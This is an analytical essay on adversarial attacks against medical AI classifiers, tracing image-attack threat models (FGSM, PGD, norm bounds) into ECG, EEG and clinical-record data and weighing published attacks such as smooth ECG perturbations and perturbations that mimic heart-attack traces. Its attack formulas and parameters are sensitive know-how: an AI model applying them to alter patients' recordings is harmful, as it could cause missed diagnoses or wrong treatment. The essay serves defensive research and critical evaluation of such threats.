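# Adversarial robustness in medical AI: how threat models from computer vision transfer to physiological and clinical data

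## The image threat model and the path a medical signal takes

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Most of what researchers know about it comes from image classifiers, programs that sort photographs into categories such as "horse" or "truck". *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) gave the field its present shape by showing that a barely visible change to a picture could make a deep neural network misclassify it. The same change could fool a second network trained on different pictures. Within a few years, researchers had repeated the attack on classifiers of retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images.

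Medicine also uses such models on data other than images. Software labels heart rhythms from a wristwatch, looks for seizures in brain recordings, forecasts blood glucose for an insulin pump and estimates from hospital records which patients are getting worse. An error can mean a missed diagnosis or a wrong dose, but the image research may not describe the danger well. An image attack usually begins with a file of pixel values that the attacker edits directly. A heart trace begins as a voltage on someone's skin and passes through several stages of electronics and software before a doctor or a device acts on it.

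### Attackers and what they can do

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopted this definition and pointed out that most papers use a narrower one, in which the input must be a slightly altered copy of something the model had handled correctly. The difference between the copy and the original is called the perturbation. The choice of definition matters in medicine because an attacker can submit another person's heart trace as their own or invent one from scratch. Both are adversarial examples under the broad definition, although neither has a perturbation to measure.

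A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of any defence, because a claim that a model is "robust" is hard to test without specifying the attacker.

Attackers have two main kinds of goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. An attacker who wants a heart monitor to miss atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, needs the monitor to output the label "normal", since the label "noise" would not help.

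*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) distinguishes the other two parts, knowledge (what the attacker can see) and capability (what the attacker can alter). In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a black-box attack as one in which the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to send it inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall anywhere between the two. An attacker who cannot see the real model can often train a substitute on similar data or on the real model's answers, compute the perturbation on the substitute, and use it on the target. This transfer attack works because models that do the same task tend to share weaknesses. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (Wu, Xu and colleagues,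 2021) gives the example of someone who buys a commercial brain-computer interface and queries it at leisure.

Researchers nonetheless do most of their testing white-box. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), a paper about language models, gives the usual reason: full access permits the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measure of a defence. An older argument comes from cryptographers, who assume that the enemy knows the system's design because designs leak. Carlini and colleagues apply that rule to machine learning. Both arguments concern how to test a defence and are not evidence that real attackers have the model's parameters.

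An attacker's capability also depends on when they have access. Evasion attacks alter the inputs to a trained model, while poisoning attacks alter its training data. A backdoor attack is a form of poisoning that requires access at both times, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to an input to trigger the error. Evasion is the most studied type of attack in the image literature, and the formulas below apply to it.

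### Computing a perturbation

Researchers limit the size of the perturbation in an evasion attack so that the attack can't turn a picture of a horse into an actual picture of a truck. The limit is a norm bound, written ε (epsilon). Under the L-infinity norm, no single pixel may change by more than ε. Under the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed ε, so an attacker can make larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to many. The perturbation set contains every perturbation within the bound.

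Image files commonly store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. The usual L-infinity bound for small photographs is 8/255, which is eight brightness steps, or about 3% of the range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, uses 8/255 for the tiny photographs in the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for the larger images in ImageNet.

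The simplest way to spend this budget is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

x is the original input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL shows which direction to change each pixel slightly to raise the loss. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign and moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction, in a single step. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, a large bound that still leaves the digits legible, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. After Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a network on both FGSM and clean examples, the figure fell to 17.9%.

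One large step is a crude search. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps and pulls the result back inside the bound after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π the projection back into the set of allowed inputs. For an L-infinity bound the projection is just clipping. Suppose a pixel starts at brightness 100 and the bound is eight steps. It may end anywhere from 92 to 108, and if an update would carry it to 110, the projection returns it to 108. A typical setting is ten updates of 2/255 each inside a bound of 8/255.

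Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the runs for each image ended at nearly the same loss. They took this as a sign that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. They then trained networks against PGD, choosing parameters that keep the loss small on the worst perturbations PGD can find. Their best network for CIFAR-10, the ten-category version of CIFAR, classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest attacks and 64% under transfer attacks.

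Progress since has been slow. The standard score is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Nobody can compute this exactly for large networks, so RobustBench runs a fixed set of four attacks and reports the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly. This can overestimate robust accuracy but not underestimate it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the 98 models that RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their mean robust accuracy is 53.44%. The most robust model reaches 75.28%, and its accuracy on unperturbed images is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

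Neither formula is specific to images. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) wrote out both for heart traces by letting x be a list of voltages, though they then had to smooth the result to make it look like a heartbeat.

### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues used a simple linear model to explain how a change of 3% per pixel can change a classifier's output. The model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If the total is above a threshold, it outputs "atrial fibrillation"; otherwise, it outputs "normal".

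A ten-second heart trace recorded at 300 samples a second gives an input of 3,000 samples. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative, and each sample can change by at most ε = 0.05. An attacker who knows the weights raises every sample that has a positive weight and lowers every sample that has a negative one, each by the full 0.05. Each change raises the score by 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 on average, so all 3,000 together raise it by 1.5.

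If the changes have the same size but random signs, about half of them raise the score and half lower it, so the net change is typically 0.0005 × √3,000, or about 0.03. The aligned perturbation changes the score about fifty times as much, even though both perturbations have the same L-infinity norm.

The gap between the effects of aligned and random changes widens as the trace gets longer. A minute of the same trace has 18,000 samples, and if the weights stay the same size, the aligned change moves the score by 9 while the random one moves it by about 0.07. Tolerance of ordinary noise is therefore poor evidence of robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with random changes of ±ε to every pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, hardly better than the 89.4% for a network without that training.

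Goodfellow and colleagues also claimed that deep networks fail because they behave almost linearly near each input, but this claim is less well supported. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it by tracing how a network's output changes along the line from an image to its FGSM counterpart. The output bent more often along that line than along random ones, the opposite of what the claim predicts. So the sum above, though exact for a linear score, is only a rough guide to deep networks. It still shows that when an input has thousands of values, an attacker can make thousands of small changes whose effects add up.

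### Five kinds of medical data

An **electrocardiogram (ECG)** records the heart's electrical activity as a voltage between electrodes on the skin. Each beat produces a small bump (the P wave) when the upper chambers activate, a sharp spike (the QRS complex) when the lower chambers activate, and a broader bump (the T wave) when the lower chambers recover. Hospitals generally record twelve views, or leads, at once, while watches and pocket devices record one.

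**EEG.** An electroencephalogram records the brain's electrical activity, usually from many electrodes on the scalp. The voltages are far lower than those from the heart. Doctors use EEG to diagnose seizures, sometimes recording for 24 hours or more. It is also the most common input to brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands such as selecting letters on a screen.

A photoplethysmogram (**PPG**) is an optical recording of the pulse. A light shines into the skin and a sensor measures how much light comes back, which varies as each heartbeat changes the volume of blood in the arteries. Many smartwatches use PPG to measure heart rate, and some also use it to check for atrial fibrillation.

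A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) has a thin sensor under the skin that measures glucose in the fluid between cells, typically every five minutes. At that rate it produces twelve readings an hour, while a single-lead ECG sampled 300 times a second produces more than a million. The readings often go to a closed-loop pump, which uses them to set the insulin dose automatically.

An electronic health record (EHR) contains diagnosis codes, laboratory values, prescriptions, dates and free text, which different people enter at irregular times. A laboratory value can go up by a small amount, such as 3%, but a diagnosis code can't because it is a category.

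When Wu and colleagues surveyed attacks on physiological signals in 2021, almost all the work they found was on EEG and ECG.

### One heartbeat, from electrode to decision

The signal path runs from the body through the sensor, amplifier, filter, digitiser, preprocessing and model to the decision. For example, when the tallest spike of a heartbeat measures 1 millivolt at the skin, the electrodes pick it up along with hum from the mains supply, slow drift from the patient's breathing and jolts from movement.

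An instrumentation amplifier enlarges the voltage difference between two electrodes and suppresses the voltage common to both. In *BioShield-12*, which describes a 3D-printed chest shield for twelve-lead recording, this stage multiplies the signal by 8, so the 1-millivolt spike becomes 8 millivolts. It favours the difference over the common part by at least 120 decibels, a factor of a million. The simpler circuit in *Multi-Parameter Vital Sign Telemedicine System Using Web Socket for COVID-19 Pandemics* achieves 75 decibels, a factor of about 5,600, and adds a driven electrode on the right leg to reduce the common voltage further. The amplifier removes most interference that reaches both electrodes equally, but it enlarges interference that reaches one more than the other, along with the heartbeat.

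BioShield-12 next filters out a narrow band around 50 hertz to remove mains hum, and then everything below 0.01 hertz to remove constant offsets and the slowest drift. A final stage amplifies the signal 100 times. Our original 1-millivolt spike is now 0.8 volts, large enough to use the digitiser's range.

Before the digitiser samples the signal, a low-pass filter has to remove fast components. *Implementation of a portable device for real-time ECG signal analysis* lists this filtering and amplification as the two main jobs of the analogue circuit. At 1,000 samples a second, a 900-hertz tone produces the same samples as a 100-hertz one, so any component that is too fast for the sampling rate and gets past the filter appears in the recording as a slower one. The digitiser then rounds each sample to the nearest step. A wireless recorder in *Polymer-based biopotential electrode-leadwire prototype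 for ECG sensing during X-ray and CT examinations* takes 500 samples a second in steps of about 2.6 microvolts, finer than the internationally recommended 5 microvolts. At that step size, the spike is about 385 steps high, and rounding removes much of any change well below one step.

KardiaMobile is a pocket ECG that consumers buy for themselves and hold with both hands. *Enhanced detection of atrial fibrillation in single-lead electrocardiograms* describes how it sends the signal to a phone as sound. The device emits a tone at 19 kilohertz, near the upper edge of human hearing, and shifts its pitch by 200 hertz for every millivolt. The phone's microphone picks up the tone, which is digitised 44,100 times a second, and software converts the pitch back into a voltage. The stored file has 300 samples a second and covers ±5 millivolts and only the frequencies from 0.5 to 40 hertz.

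That last restriction discards information about the heart. According to *Progress in Clinical Magnetocardiography*, an ECG needs frequencies up to at least 150 hertz to keep errors in wave height below 25 microvolts in 95% of adults and adolescents. A narrow band may be enough for detecting an irregular rhythm, which depends more on the timing of the beats than on their exact height. However, two devices can record the same beat as noticeably different files.

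Preprocessing software commonly cuts the recording to a fixed length and rescales it, for instance by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The resulting values are no longer in volts. An ε of 0.05 might mean 50 microvolts in one study and 5% of the standard deviation of a patient's recording in another, so a reader who wants to compare the two has to trace the scaling back to the voltage at the skin.

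Han and colleagues attacked a 13-layer network that classifies KardiaMobile recordings as "normal", "atrial fibrillation", "other rhythm" or "noise". A label affects a patient only when a person or device acts on it. An app may display the label, a cardiologist may look at the trace and overrule it, or an implanted defibrillator may act on its own reading within seconds.

The image formulas add their perturbation just before the model, so the earlier stages of the path cannot remove any of it. Wu and colleagues describe the first attacks on EEG classifiers this way, with a "jamming module" between signal processing and machine learning. At 300 samples a second, a KardiaMobile file can hold frequencies up to 150 hertz, but the path lets through only those up to 40. A perturbation that an attacker computes on the file may therefore contain frequencies above 40 hertz that a voltage at the electrodes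 could hardly have put there.

### The argument in six premises

People often warn that medical AI puts patients at risk because researchers have fooled a heart-rhythm classifier with a change that doctors could not see. That conclusion depends on six further premises, which the following sections test in this order.

1. **A small norm means a change that goes unnoticed and leaves the correct answer unchanged.** The bounds in RobustBench rest on this, and it is imperfect even for photographs. In a small human study, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated that about 10% of images attacked at 8/255 no longer fit their original label, so a model that "fails" on them may be right. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple software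 detects changes of that size almost perfectly. The norm also misses in the other direction. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see and yet very large by any of the usual norms. As for carrying the number over to medicine, 8/255 of KardiaMobile's 10-millivolt range is 0.31 millivolts, taller than a normal P wave.

2. **The attacker can deliver the change that the computer calculated.** Image papers rarely argue for this. Carlini and colleagues call direct access to the model's input features a common and often implicit assumption.

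3. **The attacker can reach the input, and knows the model or can imitate it.** White-box testing takes the knowledge for granted on purpose, in order to find the worst case. NIST describes the assumptions as very strong and black-box attacks as the most practical. Whether someone can get at a particular pump or monitor at all depends on its radio links, its software and who handles it.

4. **The attacker would choose this method.** Somebody who can alter a recording can perhaps also replace it, unplug the device or lie on a form.

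5. **A changed output is a harm.** Image benchmarks count every wrong label as one failure of equal weight. Han and colleagues' headline figure, a changed diagnosis for 74% of the traces that the network had classified correctly, likewise adds together errors that could lead to a stroke and errors that would lead to a repeat recording.

6. **A model that passes the usual tests is safer.** Croce and colleagues themselves call robustness to small norm-bounded changes "necessary but not sufficient". Carlini and colleagues defend the tests on the ground that a model which fails them will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too, an argument that supports believing bad results more than good ones. Passing also has a price. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the defended models in Bunzel's comparison were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on untouched images than undefended models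 of the same or a similar design. A hospital that accepted a loss of that kind would bear it on every ordinary patient, whether or not an attacker ever appeared.

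## When a change to a heart or brain signal counts as small

People who call a perturbation "small" may mean that its norm is below some number, that a clinician would not notice it, or that it leaves the diagnosis unchanged. Premise 1 treats these as one claim, but a change to a heart trace can meet one definition and fail the other two. Someone who holds a KardiaMobile the wrong way round records their heartbeat upside down, and *AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording* (Clifford, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports that many of its recordings were inverted in this way. Inversion moves the tip of a 1-millivolt spike by 2 millivolts, which is large by any norm, and a cardiologist sees it at once. But the spacing between beats does not change, so the trace still shows atrial fibrillation if the patient has it.

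### A bound of ten microvolts

Clifford and colleagues prepared those recordings for a 2017 competition on PhysioNet, an online archive of medical signals. Han and colleagues used the public part for their attack, which has 8,528 single-lead traces lasting from 9 seconds to about a minute: 5,076 labelled "normal", 758 "atrial fibrillation", 2,415 "other rhythm" and 279 "noise". They trained their network on 90% of the traces and attacked it on the rest, where its accuracy on the three rhythm labels averaged 88%.

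Ordinary PGD left obvious marks. As it pushes samples towards +ε or −ε, neighbouring ones often move together for a stretch and then flip, which draws small square waves on the trace, and no heart produces those. Han and colleagues therefore searched for a perturbation θ that would still fool the network after smoothing:

x′ = x + (1/m) Σᵢ θ ⊛ K(sᵢ, σᵢ)

⊛ denotes convolution, which here replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. K(s, σ) is a Gaussian kernel, a set of s weights that add up to 1 and shrink with distance d from the centre in proportion to exp(−d²/2σ²). Han and colleagues averaged the results of m = 5 kernels between 5 and 19 samples wide, or roughly 17 to 63 milliseconds. They ran 20 steps of ordinary PGD for a starting point and then 40 steps on θ, clipping θ to ±10 each time. Because the weights add up to 1, smoothing cannot move any sample beyond that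 bound.

Han and colleagues give their bound of 10 without a unit. A file header on the data's PhysioNet page, *AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording*, lists 1,000 stored units per millivolt, so one unit is 1 microvolt. The bound is therefore 10 microvolts if the network took the stored values without rescaling. *SCAR* (Jia and Liao, 2025), a later attack paper, also treats 10 microvolts as the usual limit and cites Han and colleagues for it.

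Ten microvolts is 0.1% of the device's range, about a thirtieth of what the image bound of 8/255 would allow. On standard ECG paper, which draws 1 millivolt as 10 millimetres, it is a tenth of a millimetre. It is 1% of a 1-millivolt R wave, the tall peak of the QRS complex, but 10% of a 0.1-millivolt P wave. Clinicians look for P waves to distinguish a normal rhythm from atrial fibrillation, in which P waves are absent. A single bound for the whole trace therefore lets an attacker change this diagnostic feature proportionally more than the R wave.

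The figure of 74% changed diagnoses comes from the smooth attack within this bound. For atrial fibrillation, Han and colleagues counted only a change to "normal" as a success; for the other labels, any wrong answer counted. The network also misclassified traces similar to a successful one. When they took one adversarial trace, added random noise with a standard deviation of 5 units and smoothed the result, the network misclassified all 1,000 variants. It also misclassified traces made by joining the left part of one variant to the right part of another.

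A 10-microvolt perturbation may have little effect on a system that the attacker knows less exactly. In *Decorrelative Network Architecture for Robust Electrocardiogram Classification*, Wiedeman and Wang (2022) trained an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are combined, on the same recordings and aimed the smooth attack at one member. The ensemble's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 74.9% at ε = 10, to 16.2% at ε = 50 and to 5.4% at ε = 100. Wiedeman and Wang call the smooth attack physiologically feasible. But if their units are also microvolts, the largest perturbation is as tall as the P wave in the example above, so an attacker could flatten a P wave or add one that the heart did not produce.

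### What clinicians noticed

Han and colleagues showed two specialists 250 pairs of traces, each an original and its smoothly altered copy, and asked whether both belonged to the same class. On average, the specialists said yes for 246.5 pairs and thought the class had changed in the other 1.4%. In press coverage of the 2020 *Nature Medicine* version, Healio's *Safety, reliability crucial in AI development for ECG readings* (2020) gives the same 74%, and Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020) gives the same 1.4%.

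The specialists also tried to pick out the altered trace in 100 pairs for each attack. They were right 95% of the time for ordinary PGD and 62% for the smooth attack, where guessing would give 50%. One of the two specialists scored 65% on the smooth attack, and someone guessing would do that well only about twice in a thousand tries. Lior Jankelson, the senior author, therefore slightly overstated the result when he told Healio that a human reader would see no difference. However, the test was easier than real life, where readers don't have the original trace for comparison.

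A clinician can also notice a change and still give the same diagnosis. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *ECGadv*, attacked a different network trained on the same competition data. They asked three cardiologists to diagnose 48 traces in random order, 12 originals and 36 altered copies. All three gave every altered copy the same diagnosis as its original. Some copies came from an ordinary L2 attack, which can leave rows of small peaks that Chen and colleagues call almost impossible in a real heart rhythm. The cardiologists thought the changes might be instrument noise. They were reading the intervals between the tall peaks, and most of the changes fell in the troughs.

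This design is better than asking whether two traces match, because the readers had to commit to a diagnosis without seeing the original. But the sample of 36 is so small that it would show no changes about one time in twenty even if cardiologists changed their diagnosis for 8% of such copies in the long run.

Some researchers set the bound without testing whether people who read these signals notice the change. *ECG-ATK-GAN* (2021) tried values of ε from 0.001 to 0.1 and kept those that "looked visually realistic", which were 0.01 for four attacks and 0.1 for a fifth. A bound set this way reflects an author's impression of some plots, so citing it as evidence that the attack is imperceptible would be circular.

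### Distances that forgive a shift in time

If a recording sampled 300 times a second starts one sample later, the signal shifts by 3.3 milliseconds, and no diagnosis depends on a shift that small. But where the R wave climbs 1 millivolt in 40 milliseconds, the shift changes each sample by about 83 microvolts, which is eight times the bound that Han and colleagues used.

Researchers who study time series have proposed distances that forgive such shifts. The best known, dynamic time warping (DTW), lets either signal pause while the other catches up. To compare signals X and Z, it fills in a table with a row for each sample of X and a column for each sample of Z:

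C(i, j) = d(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) + min{ C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1) }

Here d is the difference between two samples. Each cell holds d plus the smallest total among the routes leading to it, and the last cell holds the distance. The series 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 differ in two places when compared sample by sample. DTW matches the two 1s, stretches the zeros on either side and returns a distance of 0.

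Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, argue that ordinary norms can let an attack turn one kind of signal into another. In their experiments, some adversarial examples were further from the original in L2 distance than real signals from two different classes were from each other. When they plotted one of their datasets under both L2 and dynamic time warping (DTW) distance, the classes separated more cleanly under DTW. *TSFool* (2022) makes the same objection and scores attacks by DTW. Its own examples were an average distance of 0.64 from the originals, compared with 1.17 for those of PGD.

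However, Belkhouja and colleagues prove a theorem that weakens their case. For the same numerical bound, DTW allows every signal that the squared L2 distance allows, plus others. Any signal within the L2 bound whose true class has changed is therefore also within the DTW bound. Switching to DTW can exclude that signal only if the researcher also picks a tighter bound, and the theorem does not show how to choose one.

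Irregular timing is one of the main signs of atrial fibrillation, but dynamic time warping (DTW) can hide it. If someone moves each beat in a regular trace by a random amount, around a tenth of a second, DTW can match every spike to its original and measure almost no change, while a cardiologist would see an irregular rhythm. With warping restricted to, say, 10 milliseconds, DTW would ignore a one-sample shift and still detect the displaced beats, but choosing that limit requires knowing in advance which diagnosis is at stake.

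DTW is also slow. For a 30-second trace, it fills a table of 9,000 by 9,000 cells, and an attack has to refill the table at every step. Chen and colleagues measured 12.28 seconds of processor time per step for a version of DTW that works with gradients, against 0.05 seconds for L2. Belkhouja and colleagues avoid this by choosing one alignment of the two signals at random and keeping it. The distance along any single alignment is at least as large as the DTW distance, so if it is within the bound, the DTW distance is too.

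Chen and colleagues instead measured how smooth the perturbation is by taking the variance of the differences between its neighbouring samples. This measure takes no longer to compute than L2 and matches human judgement better. For each comparison, five non-experts saw an original trace and two altered copies. When one copy came from the smoothness attack and the other from the L2 attack, the majority judged the smoothness copy closer to the original in 81% of comparisons.

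A smoothness metric can also rate a clinically important change as small. Jitter that alternates between +10 and −10 microvolts from one sample to the next changes by 20 microvolts at each step, which gives a score of 400. A hump 200 microvolts high that rises over 50 milliseconds and later falls over another 50, once per second, scores only about 18, because each step on its slopes is about 13 microvolts and the rest is flat. The metric therefore rates the hump as more than twenty times smaller than the jitter, even though the jitter is barely visible on paper and a hump of that height just after the QRS complex can be a sign of a heart attack.

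*Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (2022) proposes limiting how much an attack may change the signal's statistical features. It also lets the attacker transform the signal with polynomials, which produces adversarial examples that earlier methods miss. The choice of features determines which changes count as small. For example, the mean and variance don't depend on the order of the samples, so moving flat stretches from one gap between beats to another changes neither, even if it makes a regular rhythm irregular.

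I doubt any all-purpose distance measure could do better, because which changes shouldn't matter depends on what the model is meant to detect. An atrial fibrillation detector should tolerate changes in the height of the R wave but respond to changes in its timing. A heart attack detector has to respond to changes in height in a part of the trace that the atrial fibrillation detector could largely ignore.

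### Leads that have to agree

An attack that alters a hospital ECG file can break a fixed relationship between the leads. Lead I is the voltage of the left arm minus that of the right arm, lead II is the left leg minus the right arm, and lead III is the left leg minus the left arm. Lead II therefore equals lead I plus lead III at every instant, regardless of the heart's activity.

A perturbation to an ECG can be invisible to a cardiologist and still be physically impossible, because lead II must equal the sum of leads I and III, and PGD changes each lead separately. If it raises a sample of lead II by ε and lowers leads I and III by ε each, lead II exceeds the sum of the other two by 3ε, or 30 microvolts when ε is 10 microvolts. Rounding also causes mismatches, but with steps of 5 microvolts they reach at most 7.5, since each lead is off by at most 2.5. Clinicians don't add up leads by eye,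 but a program could check the sum with one line of code.

The remaining three limb leads are also combinations of the same voltages, so the six contain only two independent signals. An attacker who knows this can perturb two leads and calculate the other four, though this limits which perturbations are possible. A false voltage at the electrodes would automatically keep the leads consistent. Single-lead recordings like KardiaMobile's have no other leads to compare, so this test could not have detected Han and colleagues' attack.

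### Brain recordings and frequency

EEG voltages at the scalp are typically in the tens of microvolts, so a perturbation that is 1% of the height of an ECG's R wave can be as large as a brain wave. Whether a change counts as small also depends on the format of the data. In *Perturbing BEAMs*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) attacked models that diagnose epilepsy from maps of brain activity. They made the maps by splitting the signal from each electrode into four frequency bands, from delta (0.5 to 4 hertz) to beta (13 to 30 hertz), calculating the average power in each band, and filling in the values between electrodes to get a coloured picture of the head. Doctors use these maps together with the raw traces.

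Yu and colleagues applied FGSM to the maps and converted the result back into voltages. The best version of the attack succeeded 80% of the time against models that read maps, but only 1% of the time against models that read the raw traces. A modified version kept the 80% success rate on maps and reached 64% on raw traces, with no increase in distortion. A perturbation computed for one format can therefore have almost no effect in another, and a neurologist cannot tell from a bound on a map's colours how the underlying trace will look.

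Perturbations to ECG and EEG can be compared by frequency. Early comparisons suggest that those below about 5 hertz do the most damage to classifiers of both signals. Keeping the attacker out of the 5–20 hertz band, which contains much of the QRS complex, helps ECG models considerably, but EEG models remain sensitive to delta-band changes even under tight limits. Wiedeman and Wang provide indirect evidence for ECG. When each network in their ensemble received only part of the spectrum, accuracy under the smooth attack at ε = 50 was 38.5% instead of 16.2%.

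Drift below 0.5 hertz in an ECG usually comes from breathing or a loose electrode, and cardiologists ignore it, but slow waves in an EEG can be a sign of disease. A limit that allows any slow perturbation because it resembles drift would therefore be easier to defend for ECGs than for EEGs.

### When readers disagree about the original

To say that a change to a trace left the diagnosis the same assumes that the original trace had a settled diagnosis. An outside company first labeled the competition data, and about 10% of the labels were checked a second time. During the competition, Clifford and colleagues asked eight experts to relabel the 1,129 recordings on which the best algorithms disagreed most, with at least three experts on each. The experts' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.245, where 0 means they agreed no more often than chance would produce and 1 means they always agreed.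 After the relabeling, the share of "other rhythm" in the hidden test set fell from 28% to 19%, although the recordings had not changed.

Han and colleagues used the public recordings, which kept nearly all their old labels. The 74% figure therefore probably includes some traces whose "correct" label experts would have disputed from the start.

Clifford and colleagues chose the hardest cases, but agreement is also limited on more ordinary ones. *Reliability of single-lead electrocardiogram interpretation to detect atrial fibrillation* (Hibbitt, Brimicombe and colleagues, 2024) compared how two highly experienced cardiologists read 1,843 thirty-second traces from a screening study of people aged 65 and over. They agreed on 86%. On 112 traces (6%), one diagnosed atrial fibrillation and the other ruled it out. Both saw atrial fibrillation in only 144 of the 270 traces where at least one did.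 A nurse had selected these patients for signs of possible atrial fibrillation, so the traces were harder than average.

The 1.4% that Han and colleagues report is much lower than that 6%. I think the difference comes mostly from what the specialists were asked, since a specialist can see that two nearly identical traces match without being sure what either shows.

Annotators also disagree about other short recordings. In *Leveraging ECG foundation models in critical care*, six annotators labelled segments from intensive-care patients, and the median kappa between pairs of them was 0.60 for normal rhythm and 0.49 for atrial fibrillation. Annotators disagree even about what counts as noise. In *Supervised SVM Transfer Learning for Modality-Specific Artefact Detection in ECG*, four annotators marked whether they could confidently make out every R wave in the normal and noisy recordings from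 the PhysioNet competition. All four agreed on 3,857 of the 5,334 recordings.

Readers agree much more often when they have more data. In *Interrater agreement in atrial fibrillation diagnosis using one-week single-lead patch ECG monitoring*, experts confirmed 194 of 200 diagnoses of atrial fibrillation made from recordings that mostly ran for several days. Hibbitt and colleagues cite a trial in which cardiologists agreed on all but 7 of 2,592 twelve-lead recordings. So the ambiguity is worst in short single-lead traces, the kind used in the best-known attacks. A study of such traces could account for this by showing readers some unaltered recordings twice, measuring how often they change their minds, and attributing to the attack only the changes beyond that rate.

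### Attacks that imitate disease

All the attacks so far are designed to go unnoticed. Jia and Liao argued in December 2025 that this is the wrong aim when a cardiologist reviews the trace, because the cardiologist will dismiss jitter as a technical fault. They argued that an attack should instead look like an illness, so that it misleads both the software and the doctor.

The SCAR method computes a universal perturbation, one fixed change that it adds to every recording. The perturbation can be up to 0.1 millivolts in the limb leads and the first chest lead, V1, and up to 0.2 millivolts in the other chest leads, V2 to V6. These limits are ten to twenty times the bound in Han and colleagues' attack. The perturbation must also stay below 15 hertz and vary smoothly over about 50 milliseconds. SCAR doesn't constrain the limb leads relative to one another, so the mismatch between them could in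 principle reach 0.3 millivolts.

SCAR had a success rate of 82.5% against the network Jia and Liao used to compute it. Its success rates were 58.1% and 31.0% on two networks of other designs, and 29.2% and 35.4% on two other collections of recordings. Jia and Liao did not target a particular label, but in 90.2% of the successes the network's output was "myocardial infarction", a heart attack. The perturbation raised the ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave, as many heart attacks do.

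Jia and Liao report that cardiologists found changes within the 0.2-millivolt cap plausible as disease, but they don't say how many cardiologists took part or how many traces they read. Other evidence makes it believable that a forged trace could fool cardiologists. *Synthetic electrocardiograms for Brugada syndrome* (2025) tested seven cardiologists, each with more than 15 years' experience, on 2,244 ECGs. Half came from patients with Brugada syndrome, an inherited rhythm disorder with a distinctive trace, and a neural network generated the other half. The cardiologists were right about 40% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

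But if the forgery is good enough, the model may not have made a mistake. International criteria for heart attacks treat new ST elevation as significant at 0.1 millivolts or more in most leads. In leads V2 and V3, the threshold is 0.15 to 0.25 millivolts, depending on age and sex. SCAR's caps reach or exceed most of these thresholds. A cardiologist who suspects a heart attack after seeing that much elevation has read the trace correctly, so the same answer from a network is also correct.

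Whether SCAR counts as a successful attack depends on whether the label describes the patient or the trace. If it describes the patient, the attack worked, since the patient is healthy and the output is "heart attack". But submitting another patient's recording would work the same way, and no improvement to the network could have stopped it, because the false evidence is in the trace. If the label describes the trace, the network is wrong only on recordings that cardiologists, unaware of their origin, would still call free of infarction. The 82.5% figure counts both these recordings and those that cardiologists would no longer call free of infarction. Jia and Liao mention that with a limit of 5 hertz, SCAR's altered traces become visually indistinguishable from the originals, which makes that version much closer to an ordinary adversarial example.

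Jia and Liao added SCAR examples to a model's training data as a defence. The resulting model withstood SCAR 90.2% of the time, with 71.2% accuracy on unaltered recordings, and they conclude that it had learned to tell true disease from forgery. It may instead have learned to discount ST elevation, in which case it would miss real heart attacks. Comparing the model's detection rate on genuine infarctions before and after the extra training could distinguish these explanations, which overall accuracy cannot do.

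## Attacks on clinical records, where there is no natural measure of distance

Every sample in a heart trace is a voltage, so a single limit, such as 10 microvolts, can apply to the whole trace. A hospital record has no common unit. It might hold a potassium level of 4.8 millimoles per litre, a heart rate of 82, a code for type 2 diabetes and a nurse's note. Adding 1 to the heart rate makes no practical difference, but adding 1 to the potassium takes it well past the normal limit of about 5, and a doctor would look for the cause.

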